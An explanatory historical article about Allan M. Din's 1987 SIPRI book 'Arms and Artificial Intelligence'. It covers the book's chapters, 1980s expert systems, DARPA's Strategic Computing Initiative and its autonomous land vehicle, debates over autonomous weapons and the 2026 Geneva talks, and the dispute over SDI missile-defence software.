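# Allan M. Din and SIPRI's 1987 book "Arms and Artificial Intelligence"

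## Allan Din, SIPRI and the making of the book

*Arms and Artificial Intelligence: Weapon and Arms Control Applications of Advanced Computing* is a twelve-chapter book on the military uses of computers, especially programs that imitate human reasoning. Oxford University Press published it in 1987 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Allan M. Din, a physicist who had turned to arms control, edited the book and wrote the first and last chapters. Thirteen other contributors wrote the ten in between. Three of the authors were Soviet, and by SIPRI's count the whole group came from six countries.

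Sweden founded SIPRI in 1966 to mark 150 years of unbroken peace, and in 1987 the Swedish Parliament still paid most of the institute's costs. Its governing board included members from both German states (SIPRI, 1987), which helps to explain why a Stockholm institute could publish American and Soviet authors in the same book.

Two American programmes of 1983 had made the subject urgent. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was President Reagan's plan to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a plan by DARPA, the US military research agency, to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" (DARPA, *Strategic Computing*, 1983).

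### From field theory to arms control

Din, born in 1945, began in theoretical physics. In 1983 he was at the University of Lausanne. His best-known papers, most of them written with W. J. Zakrzewski, concern sigma models. The library of the physics laboratory CERN lists one of these, Din and Zakrzewski (1984), *Further properties of classical solutions in Grassmannian sigma models*, under the name "Din, Allan M". The full name, field and years all fit, so the physicist and the arms control writer are almost certainly the same man.

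A sigma model describes a field whose value at each point is itself a point in some curved space. In the CP^(N−1) model, that space consists of all the complex lines through the origin of an N-dimensional complex space. Physicists like the two-dimensional CP^(N−1) model because it shares several features with the much harder theory of the strong nuclear force. One of them is the instanton, a solution of the field equations that sits at a minimum of the action (the quantity those equations hold stationary) and that topology prevents from unwinding. Din and Zakrzewski (1980), in *Embeddings of classical solutions of O(2p+1) nonlinear sigma-models*, showed that a system of instantons and anti-instantons can also solve the equations. These mixed solutions are saddle points, where the action is stationary but not at a minimum.

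The two physicists then proved that they had found every solution on the sphere whose action is finite. Each can be reached by starting with a solution built from holomorphic functions (functions of a complex variable that have a derivative) and applying a "raising" operation up to N−1 times. Thirty years later, Post and Grundland (2010) were still reinterpreting and generalising the proof in *Analysis of CP^(N−1) sigma models via projective structure*.

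None of this concerned weapons, but by 1983 Din had turned to them in a five-page article for the *Journal of Peace Research*, *Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space* (Din, 1983). He argued that the militarisation of space was accelerating and would probably reach a climax in the second half of the decade, and that space-based weapons would raise the risk of deliberate or accidental nuclear war. Existing treaties, including the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, offered less and less protection, and he thought stopping the trend would take a special effort.

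Din was at SIPRI by 1986. *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter in that year's *Yearbook*, lists him among seven authors, five of whom worked for two research groups in Washington. They followed the arsenals of the five nuclear powers through 1985 and judged that the superpower talks in Geneva seemed to depend on an agreement about strategic defences, which they thought unlikely. They also recorded that the Soviet Union had stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and that neither the United States nor Britain would join the moratorium or reopen talks on a full ban. Din wrote about test bans again, this time alone, in the six-page article *Nuclear Test Bans* (1987). It is the second of the two articles in the Peace Research Institute Oslo's (PRIO) bibliography *Allan M. Din*.

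His first known piece on military computing is a short essay, "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities", whose title emphasizes only the dangers. It is chapter 18 of SIPRI's *Arms and Disarmament* (1986), a volume for the institute's twentieth anniversary made up mostly of shortened versions of longer SIPRI studies. The volume had a part on nuclear armaments, with a chapter on command and control, and another part on the contemporary battlefield, but Din's essay appears in the part on the military use of outer space, directly after chapters on SDI and the arms race in orbit. This placement suggests that in 1986 SIPRI still thought of strategic computing as a branch of the space weapons problem, a year before it published a separate book on the subject.

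(Another Allan worked on related matters for SIPRI in these years. Allan S. Krass wrote the institute's 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* and the chapter on verification technology in the 1987 *Yearbook*. Din wrote neither.)

### The plan of the book

Din's *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) has 229 pages plus front matter, according to its catalogue entry, so its chapters average fewer than twenty pages. A bookseller's entry describes Din, the editor, as a Senior Research Fellow at SIPRI. He arranged the material in four parts.

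| Part | Chapters, by author and subject |
|---|---|
| I. Overview and summary | 1. Din: what AI might do for weapons and for arms control |
| II. AI concepts and computer technology | 2. Robert Dale: the ideas of AI<br>3. Lennart E. Fahlén: the hardware it needs<br>4. Alex M. Andrew: human and machine intelligence in conflict |
| III. Military and strategic implications | 5. S. Ingvar Åkersten: DARPA's programme<br>6. Randolph Nikutta: the automated battlefield<br>7. Herbert Lin: software for strategic defence<br>8. Gennady B. Kochetkov, Vladimir P. Averchev and Viktor M. Sergeev: AI and disarmament |
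| IV. Applications in arms control analysis | 9. Torleiv Orhaug: computers in treaty monitoring<br>10. Paul K. Davis: simulating nuclear strategy<br>11. Steven J. Brams and Marc Kilgour: verification and stability in game theory<br>12. Din: ARMCO-1, a program for nuclear arms control |

SIPRI's list doesn't include the authors' institutions, but other sources document the long careers of three of them. Davis was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research organisation. Brams taught politics at New York University, and Kilgour taught mathematics at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada.

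SIPRI's web page for the book has this list and a summary, but not the text of any of the twelve chapters. The titles give each chapter's subject but not its argument.

SIPRI presented the book as "the first attempt to present a broad overview" of information technology, and machine intelligence in particular, in the context of international security. But *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman, also appeared in 1987. Jon Jacky wrote a chapter for it on DARPA's programme, which he included in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his pieces from 1985 to 1987. He had already reported on a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered by the national press, in which four prominent computer scientists argued over the computing that SDI would require. SIPRI's claim therefore depends on the word "broad", which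 has some justification because a third of the book's chapters deal with how computers could help arms control, a separate question from whether the weapons would work.

### What "artificial intelligence" meant in 1987

The three chapters of Part II introduced readers to a field very different from the AI of the 2020s. Most researchers then thought that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols. Their programs stored statements about the world and reasoned by deriving new statements from them or by searching through possible sequences of steps. The commercial success of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or a geologist, sometimes for months, and turned what the specialist did into rules.

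Suppose an intelligence service wants help in reading satellite pictures of a foreign bomber base. Four invented rules will do:

1. IF fuel trucks stand beside the bombers AND the crews are back from leave, THEN the base is readying its bombers.
2. IF the base is readying its bombers AND the calendar shows no exercise, THEN the activity is unexplained.
3. IF the activity is unexplained AND neighbouring bases show the same activity, THEN alert the commander.
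4. IF the activity is unexplained AND neighbouring bases are quiet, THEN request another satellite pass.

An analyst types in four facts: there are fuel trucks, the crews are back, the calendar is empty and the neighbouring bases are quiet. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares these facts with the IF-side of each rule. At first only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds "the base is readying its bombers" to the facts and starts again. Now rule 2 fits, and the engine adds its conclusion too. On the third round rule 4 fits and rule 3 does not, and the program recommends another satellite pass. Engineers call this forward chaining. The engine can also run backwards. It starts with a question ("should we alert the commander?"), works out which facts would settle it, and prompts the analyst for them one at a time.

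Evidence is seldom certain, and many systems expressed its certainty as a number. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, gave each conclusion the certainty of its weakest premise multiplied by the strength of the rule. If the analyst is 0.9 sure of the fuel trucks and 0.7 sure about the crews, and rule 1 has a strength of 0.8, the conclusion that the base is readying its bombers gets a certainty of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If rule 2 has a strength of 0.9 and the empty calendar is certain, "unexplained" gets 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. These figures are a specialist's hunches combined by a fixed formula, and they are not probabilities, although they look like them.

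The great merit of such a system is that anyone can inspect it. When asked why it requested another satellite pass, it prints rules 4, 2 and 1 with the facts that triggered them. An officer who thinks rule 2 is foolish can delete it. Its weakness is that it can't account for anything nobody wrote down. If the base is loading relief supplies after an earthquake, the program has no rule about earthquakes, so it calls the activity unexplained with the same confidence as before. A further difficulty is that no specialist has ever managed a nuclear exchange, so the rules for one can only come from theory and exercises, whereas a doctor's rules come from patients who recovered or died.

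Fahlén's subject was hardware, which mattered because symbolic reasoning was slow. A rule with three conditions, checked naively against 100 facts, has 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, possible matches in each round. Programmers avoided most of that work by storing partial matches. Manufacturers also sold computers designed around Lisp, the language AI researchers favoured, and laboratories built machines with many processors working at once. Computers for military use also had to fit into a vehicle or an aircraft and produce an answer before the situation changed.

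Rules of this sort face their hardest test in conflict, Andrew's subject, because an opponent, unlike the bacteria MYCIN was built to identify, can learn the rules and evade them. An air force that learned of the four rules above could park fuel trucks beside its bombers every week until analysts ignored them, or fuel the bombers at night under cover. A human analyst may notice a trick that no one has described before, but also tires and cannot compare thousands of reports a minute.

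Today's systems learn instead. To build one for the bomber base, engineers would collect thousands of old pictures, label each with what happened next, and let a neural network adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs matched the labels. No one writes a rule about fuel trucks, and no single number in the finished network represents such a rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) puts machine learning at the core of the AI "renaissance" that began around 2010. In the executive summary of an earlier SIPRI volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin (2019) reported the main complaints against machine learning: the systems were brittle and could fail badly on tasks slightly unlike those in their training, their workings were opaque, and a simple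 trick on a sensor might defeat them.

Two of those three complaints also apply to the expert systems of 1987. Opacity is new, and it may be the worst of the three for a commander, who no longer has a printed chain of rules to read. Models have become far more general since 2019, so the complaint about brittleness is somewhat weaker. But relevant experience is still scarce. No archive holds pictures of air bases on the eve of a war between nuclear powers, so a network can't learn from them, just as a knowledge engineer had no specialist to interview.

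### Reception and later traces

A list of SIPRI publications has twelve titles for 1987, including this book and three on space weapons, satellites and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. No other title on the list between 1969 and 1994 mentions computing or artificial intelligence, so the institute did not follow the book with a series. A three-page notice, *Book Review* (1989), appeared two years after the book, which then cost £25.

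SIPRI returned to the subject three decades later with a two-year project that produced both of the reports by Boulanin and others. In the preface to the 2019 volume, the institute's director, Dan Smith, called the project "a first attempt to present a nuanced analysis" of how AI could affect the global strategic landscape. This resembles the claim made in 1987, but the two can both be true because the works differ in scope. Din's book surveyed information technology across weapons and arms control, while the later project focused on how machine learning and autonomy would affect relations between nuclear powers.

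It is unclear whether the newer authors had the older book in mind. Boulanin's introduction gives examples of the "growing literature" on military AI that all date from 2014 or later, which is unsurprising for a growing literature. The volume does discuss the Cold War. One chapter draws lessons from Soviet and American automation of nuclear warning and command, and another includes a box on the computers in Soviet missile defence.

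## The Strategic Computing Initiative and AI on the battlefield

Part III of Din's book moves from AI techniques to their military uses. Its first chapter, by S. Ingvar Åkersten, is about the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the book calls the Strategic Computing Programme. DARPA issued its plan for the programme on 28 October 1983 and used a story about a radar to argue for the programme's military value.

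The radar's designers had meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. In a recent war, however, the enemy had the same model. Enemy pilots approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but soldiers in the field could not program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt.

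### DARPA's plan

DARPA arranged the programme in layers. The bottom layer was shared infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service for quickly turning chip designs into chips. The next layer was the chips, first in silicon and later in gallium arsenide, for uses that needed low power and resistance to radiation. The chips would go into new kinds of computer, many with processors working in parallel, and these would run programs for vision, speech, natural language and expert reasoning. The top layer consisted of three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" for combat aircraft, and a battle management system for the admiral commanding an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

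Requirements passed down through the same layers. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h has to interpret its surroundings at a certain rate, which determines how fast its computer must be and therefore what the chips must do. DARPA called this "pull" and chose the applications partly for how much they would demand of the underlying technology. It was willing to replace the land vehicle with an underwater one, or the naval system with one that managed land battles.

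The budget reflects that priority. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over the first five years, including $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Of the $295 million for the first three years, the military applications were to get $48 million, or 16 per cent. Most of the rest was for general computing research and the infrastructure to support it.

The technical targets were far beyond the computers of the day. A typical expert system in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules for navigation alone, applied at 7,000 a second. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers had to fit into 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds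 and use less than a kilowatt. The naval system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion to understand English. For the aircraft, just monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems could take several thousand rules.

The planned systems differed in how much they would leave to people. The pilot's associate was to take over chores and warn of malfunctions, "not replacing but complementing the pilot". Each pilot would train his own, for instance to adjust the controls to his taste if a wing was damaged. The naval system would go further. It would list the enemy's possible intentions, rank them, generate possible responses, simulate each one and explain which looked best. The commander would then choose, and the system would write and distribute the orders. The land vehicle would be given a destination and a mission and would work out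 the rest. DARPA's example was reconnaissance, but it also imagined autonomous vehicles on "attack missions".

Missile defence was the extreme case. DARPA wrote that events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems", although the decisions would also be complex and unpredictable. It noted that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly. Under this plan, the amount of human control depends mainly on the time available. That is a sensible engineering rule, but it gives people the least control in some of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

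### From camera image to steering command

The land vehicle is the easiest of the three applications to judge, because it either stayed on the road or did not. Martin Marietta, an American aerospace company, built it on an eight-wheeled diesel chassis with a fibreglass shell. Its first task was to follow a paved road. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, a 1987 paper by four of the company's engineers (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues), describes how it did so in a cycle of roughly six steps.

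1. A colour video camera, tilted about 17 degrees below the horizon, takes a picture. The computer notes the vehicle's position and heading at that moment.
2. For every pixel, the computer takes half the red value and subtracts half the blue value. Pavement is bluish and roadside dirt is reddish, so dirt gets the higher score.
3. The computer labels every pixel below a threshold as road. It sets the threshold afresh for each picture, by sampling pixels in the area where the last picture suggests the road should now be.
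4. It traces the edges of the road region and converts them into points in three dimensions, measured from the vehicle.
5. A program called Reasoning fits a smooth path to these points and joins it to the path the vehicle is already following.
6. A program called Pilot compares the path with the vehicle's actual position, heading and speed, and sends the steering and speed commands that will reduce the differences.

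The first four steps took just over two seconds. At 20 km/h the vehicle covered about 11 metres in that time, so it steered along a stored path rather than directly by the camera.

The method could fail in shade, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pavement pixel has a red value of 100 and a blue value of 110, and so scores 50 − 55 = −5. Sunlit dirt, with red at 150 and blue at 90, scores 75 − 45 = 30. A threshold of 10 separates the two. If a tree's shade cuts the dirt's values to 40 and 24, its score drops to 8, and the computer classifies it as road. Turk and colleagues found that shadows, potholes, dirt on the road and patches of new tarmac all disrupted their original way of setting the threshold. As one remedy, they tried measuring blue as a share of a pixel's total brightness, which works if the light in the shade is about the same colour as the light outside it.

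### What the vehicle achieved

According to Lockheed Martin, which Martin Marietta later became part of, the vehicle drove itself a little over half a mile in May 1985, steered by six racks of computers, in front of 80 military and academic officials. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, written in 2002 for a study of unmanned ground vehicles, gives DARPA's targets and most of the results.

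| Setting and year | Target | Speed in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Road, 1985 | 10 km/h | 3 km/h on average, over 1 km |
| Road, 1986 | None given | 10 km/h in June, 20 km/h in October |
| Road, 1990 | 80 km/h | Project over |
| Open country, 1987 | 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| Open country, 1989 | 10 km/h | No faster run reported |

(The October 1986 date comes from Turk and colleagues, who were there. The Academies put the same speed in 1987.)

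In August 1987 the vehicle made the first autonomous trip over open ground that relied on sensor data, and over the following year it steered around scrub oaks, rocks and gullies for several kilometres at a time. But it completed only about three-quarters of its runs, and the engineers had picked routes without obstacles too small for it to detect, which meant anything under two or three feet high. It drove only by day and in dry conditions. Ditches were a major problem, and it might treat a dense bush as a wall even when it could have pushed through. No one had begun work on recognising features of tactical importance, such as a line of trees where an enemy might hide.

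The shortfall was partly due to slow computers. When the project ended in 1989, the vehicle's machines ran at about 100 million instructions a second, at most a hundredth of the speed DARPA had thought vision would require.

A different method met the road target soon afterwards. At Carnegie Mellon University, a neural network called ALVINN learned to drive from a person's example, including which features of the road mattered. It passed 80 km/h in 1991, a year after DARPA's date. ALVINN came too late to be used in the land vehicle. The 1983 plan had relied on rules supplied by experts, and ALVINN needed none. It still had limits, and one network had trouble after someone cut the tall grass beside the road and the grass turned brown.

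The National Academies nonetheless credit the land vehicle with a lasting contribution. Its engineers learned to have one part of the program plan a route over minutes while another reacted several times a second to avoid rocks. Later robot vehicles depended on this arrangement.

The wider programme continued after the land vehicle project ended. DARPA had expected spending to peak around 1990 and then fall as the programme met its goals. Instead, the agency's interest shifted towards high-performance computing in general, and machine intelligence lost its central place. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme from 1983 to 1993, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative. The land vehicle was a failure measured against the 1983 plan, but it was probably worth the money for what it revealed about the difficulties of driving.

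### The case for an automated battlefield, and against it

Randolph Nikutta's chapter covers the wider subject of automating the tactical battlefield, where tanks, aircraft and artillery fight each other directly. DARPA's plan contains the main arguments for automation. Faster weapons with longer ranges had made battles faster, and crews in tanks and aircraft were receiving more information than they could use. Headquarters staffs kept growing because they had to consider more possibilities in less time. The United States also counted on better weapons to offset an enemy's larger numbers, and DARPA claimed that intelligent defences against "massed forces" would make a major war less likely. A robot could also scout deep behind enemy lines or carry ammunition without putting a driver at risk.

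Jacky, a critic of the programme, devoted a 38-page chapter of *Computers in Battle* to it. By his later summary, much of the chapter concerned people and institutions. He described how DARPA, which had largely launched American computer science as a "benevolent" sponsor of general research, had become "militant and politicized". He accused the programme's advocates in the Defense Department of answering criticism with bluster, and computer scientists who took its money of making excuses for it. He also reported the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" made for AI at the time. His summary is openly partisan, but the land vehicle's record supports his view of the predictions.

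The technical side of the dispute centred on brittleness, and DARPA's radar story can support either side. DARPA took it to show that rigid programs fail and that more intelligent ones are necessary. A sceptic could reply that an expert system with no rule for this trick would also have lost the four aircraft.

DARPA answered that an expert system's rules, unlike the radar's software, could be corrected quickly. Quick correction would help against a second attack but not the first, which may be the one that matters in a short war.

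Misidentification is a related worry. A vehicle that mistakes a bush for a wall loses a minute, but a weapon that misidentifies a bus may kill everyone on board. Keeping a person in charge of the final choice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. DARPA's pilot and admiral kept the important decisions, as the defenders could point out, but the naval system was supposed to interpret the data, estimate the enemy's intentions, generate the options and predict how each would turn out before the admiral chose. If it misinterpreted the situation at the start, every option on the screen would be based on that mistake, and an admiral with two minutes to decide would have little chance of noticing.

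DARPA's best reply was its cautious plan to develop the pilot's associate in stages and test it continually with combat pilots in simulators before putting it in an aircraft.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

The debate is now mostly about autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A 2012 Pentagon directive uses almost the same definition. Taken literally, this definition includes some old weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that some defensive weapons have long been able to detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells on their own. Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, prefer to call these weapons "automatic" because they repeat set actions against objects in a fairly controlled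 setting. They reserve "autonomous" for machines that roam for longer in open surroundings and attack vehicles, buildings or people, but admit that many systems fall in between.

In 2017 they wrote that weapons of the second kind were not yet operational, but that is out of date. By November 2026, activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflicts, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

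American policy does not forbid such weapons. The Pentagon's directive, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor was "more willing to delegate authority to machines".

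Work's exception in 2016 is close to what DARPA wrote about missile defence in 1983. He need not have borrowed it, since anyone who compares the speed of a missile with the speed of a human decision is likely to reach the same conclusion. His second point, that the enemy might have fewer scruples, does not appear in DARPA's reasoning about massed forces, which was concerned with the enemy having more soldiers.

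The defenders have also added that autonomous weapons need no radio link, which an enemy could jam or hijack, and do not have to wait for a distant operator to respond. Some even expect these weapons to be more humane than soldiers, because machines feel no fear or anger and have no instinct to save themselves, so they could hold their fire until they were sure of the target.

The critics' case has changed more. *Computers in Battle* asked in its subtitle whether military computers would work. Many critics still doubt that a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant or judge whether an attack is proportionate, as the laws of war require. But they now also raise two questions that would remain even if the technology worked perfectly: who would be responsible for an unlawful killing, since no court can try a machine, and whether letting an algorithm decide who dies violates human dignity.

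Altmann and Sauer add a worry that applies if the technology works fairly well. The Strategic Computing Initiative had to pay for new chips and computers, but today's armed forces can take much of what they need from civilian industry. The laser sensors that guide self-driving cars, for example, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Smaller states, and perhaps non-state groups, could therefore build crude autonomous weapons, whose spread would be much harder to control than that of nuclear technology. Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race, and crises that escalate faster than people can intervene. Here the link to the 1980s is explicit, because they take their definitions of stability from a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

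SIPRI has continued to publish on the subject. In September 2025 it issued *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac, three months after publishing a comparison of autonomous weapons with AI systems that support human decisions about targets. The land vehicle and the naval system of 1983 differed in much the same way. The distinction also matters for law, since a treaty on weapons that attack by themselves need not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer.

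### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the obvious place to start them, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so.

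*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' midweek count of supporting states. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a commitment to binding rules. Magnus Løvold, who followed the drafting closely, works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. His article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the commitment weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft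 still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of them, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal force remains undecided.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but says it was Russia that refused the final compromise. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, ABC News reported. Russia and the United States both keep a veto over whatever the talks produce by 2028, so even the small difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may matter. Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

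## Software for missile defence and nuclear warning

Missile defence was the task for which DARPA expected to rely almost completely on machines. Herbert Lin, who had published his doubts about it in 1985, wrote the chapter on it in Din's book, "Software and systems issues in strategic defence". In February 1985 he circulated a draft paper at MIT, asking in the title whether the software was "an insoluble problem". The final version, Lin (1985), had a more neutral title, *Software for ballistic missile defense*. That December, his Scientific American article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, appeared under a warning that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible".

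The best-known critic was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He sat on a panel that advised the SDI organisation about battle management, the computing that tracks targets, assigns weapons to them and checks the results. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed with his letter eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The remaining members published their conclusions that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985).

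### What the computers had to do

Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Parnas listed what the software would have to do, and in rough order it comes to this:

1. Detect the launches and warn commanders.
2. Work out where each missile came from, its path and its likely target.
3. Decide which sensor follows each object and which weapon shoots at it.
4. Separate warheads from decoys.
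5. Aim and fire each weapon.
6. Check whether the shot destroyed the target.

The Eastport panel set out how long the computers would have in each phase of an intercontinental missile's flight.

| Phase | Time | What the defence faces |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | One large, fragile missile with a very hot exhaust |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About ten warheads from each missile, plus decoys |
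| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Warheads alone, once the atmosphere has slowed the lighter decoys |

Reginald Adams, a US Air Force captain, later compared the two sides in a master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990). Drawing on Lin's December article, Adams described an attack of thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about half an hour.

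The best time to shoot down a missile was the boost phase, when one hit would destroy ten warheads. But only weapons in orbit could reach a missile so early, and a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one country. The panel assumed the weapons had a range of 2,000 km, so each satellite could cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles were launched from one place, only one satellite in 40 could fire at them.

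### Ten million lines

An official study in 1983 estimated that the software would need 10 million lines of code. Adams found later estimates of 20 million and more than 40 million.

If programmers tested the smallest of these programs, which has ten million lines, until only one fault remained in every 1,000 lines (an illustrative rate), it would still contain 10,000 faults. Each repair can introduce a new error, with a probability that Adams, citing Lin's article, put at 5 to 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, 10,000 repairs would create 2,000 new faults, whose repair would create another 400, and so on, for a total of 12,500 repairs. At 50 per cent, the total would be 20,000. These totals assume that the programmers can find every fault, although some appear only under a rare combination of events.

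Most of the 10,000 faults would probably do little harm, so the total isn't very informative. Parnas agreed in a letter that Adams quotes: "Error statistics make excellent diversions but they do not matter." He wanted to know whether anyone could find the serious errors before the system's first use.

Ten million lines of code is also less daunting than it was in 1985. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is now several times that long. But people use Linux every day and report its faults, which would not happen with a missile defence.

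### Why Parnas did not trust the software

His main objection was that the requirements depended on the enemy. A programmer writing code to recognise warheads must make assumptions about how warheads and decoys look and move. Suppose the program classifies any object that cools quickly as a decoy, because a balloon holds less heat than a warhead. An enemy who guesses this can put a small heater in the balloon. The program would then work as its author intended but fail to identify the balloon as a decoy. Lin's article raised similar problems, such as what the defence should do about a missile from a third country, or a Soviet missile on its way to East Germany.

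Testing could not make up for this, because nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack. Parnas noted that even a small change to military aircraft software goes through ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, yet errors still turn up in combat. Lin cited the American military's worldwide command network, which handled messages well in routine use but slowed badly when an exercise connected more regional centres.

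Armed forces usually deal with software errors by fixing them in the field. Parnas recalled programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A war lasting half an hour would leave no time for such repairs. He also did not expect the system to keep working with some of its parts out of action. Engineers had achieved this only where failures were rare, predictable and independent, where the computers had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An enemy attack on the defence itself would violate all of these conditions.

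He was harsher still about AI. He said that rules taken from human specialists turned out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that researchers patched them case by case until nobody could predict what the program would do. For some of SDI's tasks, such as reliably telling warheads from decoys in space, there weren't even any specialists to consult.

Machine learning would have too few examples to learn from, because an enemy will keep its best decoys secret. A mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas thought that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI. The proofs he had seen also covered programs of well under 500 lines, though researchers have since proved much longer ones correct.

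### The Eastport panel's answer

The panel conceded that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible and that AI would not be enough by itself. It also criticised SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later for less than 5 per cent of the cost. Yet it concluded that the necessary software could be developed within the next several years if its designers gave up the idea of one tightly coordinated system.

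The panel wanted small "battle groups" of satellites that could fight largely on their own. They would waste some shots, because two groups might fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, the groups needed about 20 per cent more shots than they would have with perfect coordination. But the software would be much simpler, and an error in one group would not spread to the others. Humans could also keep control, since commanders could authorise some groups to fire and not others.

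Testing would also become easier. If a nuclear missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners assume that about 80 per cent of such missiles will do so in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't cause another's. The panel hoped to judge the whole defence the same way, by testing one group and scaling up the result.

That only works if the groups fail independently. If each of 100 groups has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, about five will fail and the other 95 will keep working. But if all 100 run the same program, and a new kind of decoy has a 5 per cent chance of fooling it, there is a 5 per cent chance that every group fails at once. The panel suggested buying the groups from different manufacturers, which would help with ordinary programming errors. It would help less if all the manufacturers relied on the same wrong intelligence about Soviet decoys.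 The panel also admitted that some coordination in midcourse was too valuable to give up and that only simulation could test it.

The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. Parnas took Reagan's words literally, according to Adams, while Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, thought any progress towards a defence was worth having. Frederick Brooks, another computer scientist who thought the software feasible, asked how good the defence needed to be. If 10,000 warheads are on their way, a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of them lets ten through. Those ten would be a catastrophe for the cities they hit, but a Soviet general planning a first strike could not count on it succeeding. Parnas had the stronger argument about Reagan's goal, and the panel had a reasonable case for its more modest one.

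Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories compared SDI with the American telephone network, which worked despite being huge and full of errors. But people at Bell Laboratories told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected to the network, even after rigorous tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) dealt with the dispute at length, and Adams quotes its finding that there would be "no way to ensure" against catastrophic failure on first use. The Heritage Foundation, which supported SDI, listed this among the critics' "incorrect assertions". The United States never built the system, so there was no evidence from its use to settle the dispute.

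### Two false alarms

No chapter title in Din's book mentions nuclear command or early warning, which uses satellites, radars and computers to detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. The chapters closest to the subject are Lin's and one on simulating nuclear strategy. The warning computers, unlike those planned for SDI, already existed, and some had failed. Alan Borning, a computer scientist, examined these failures in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987).

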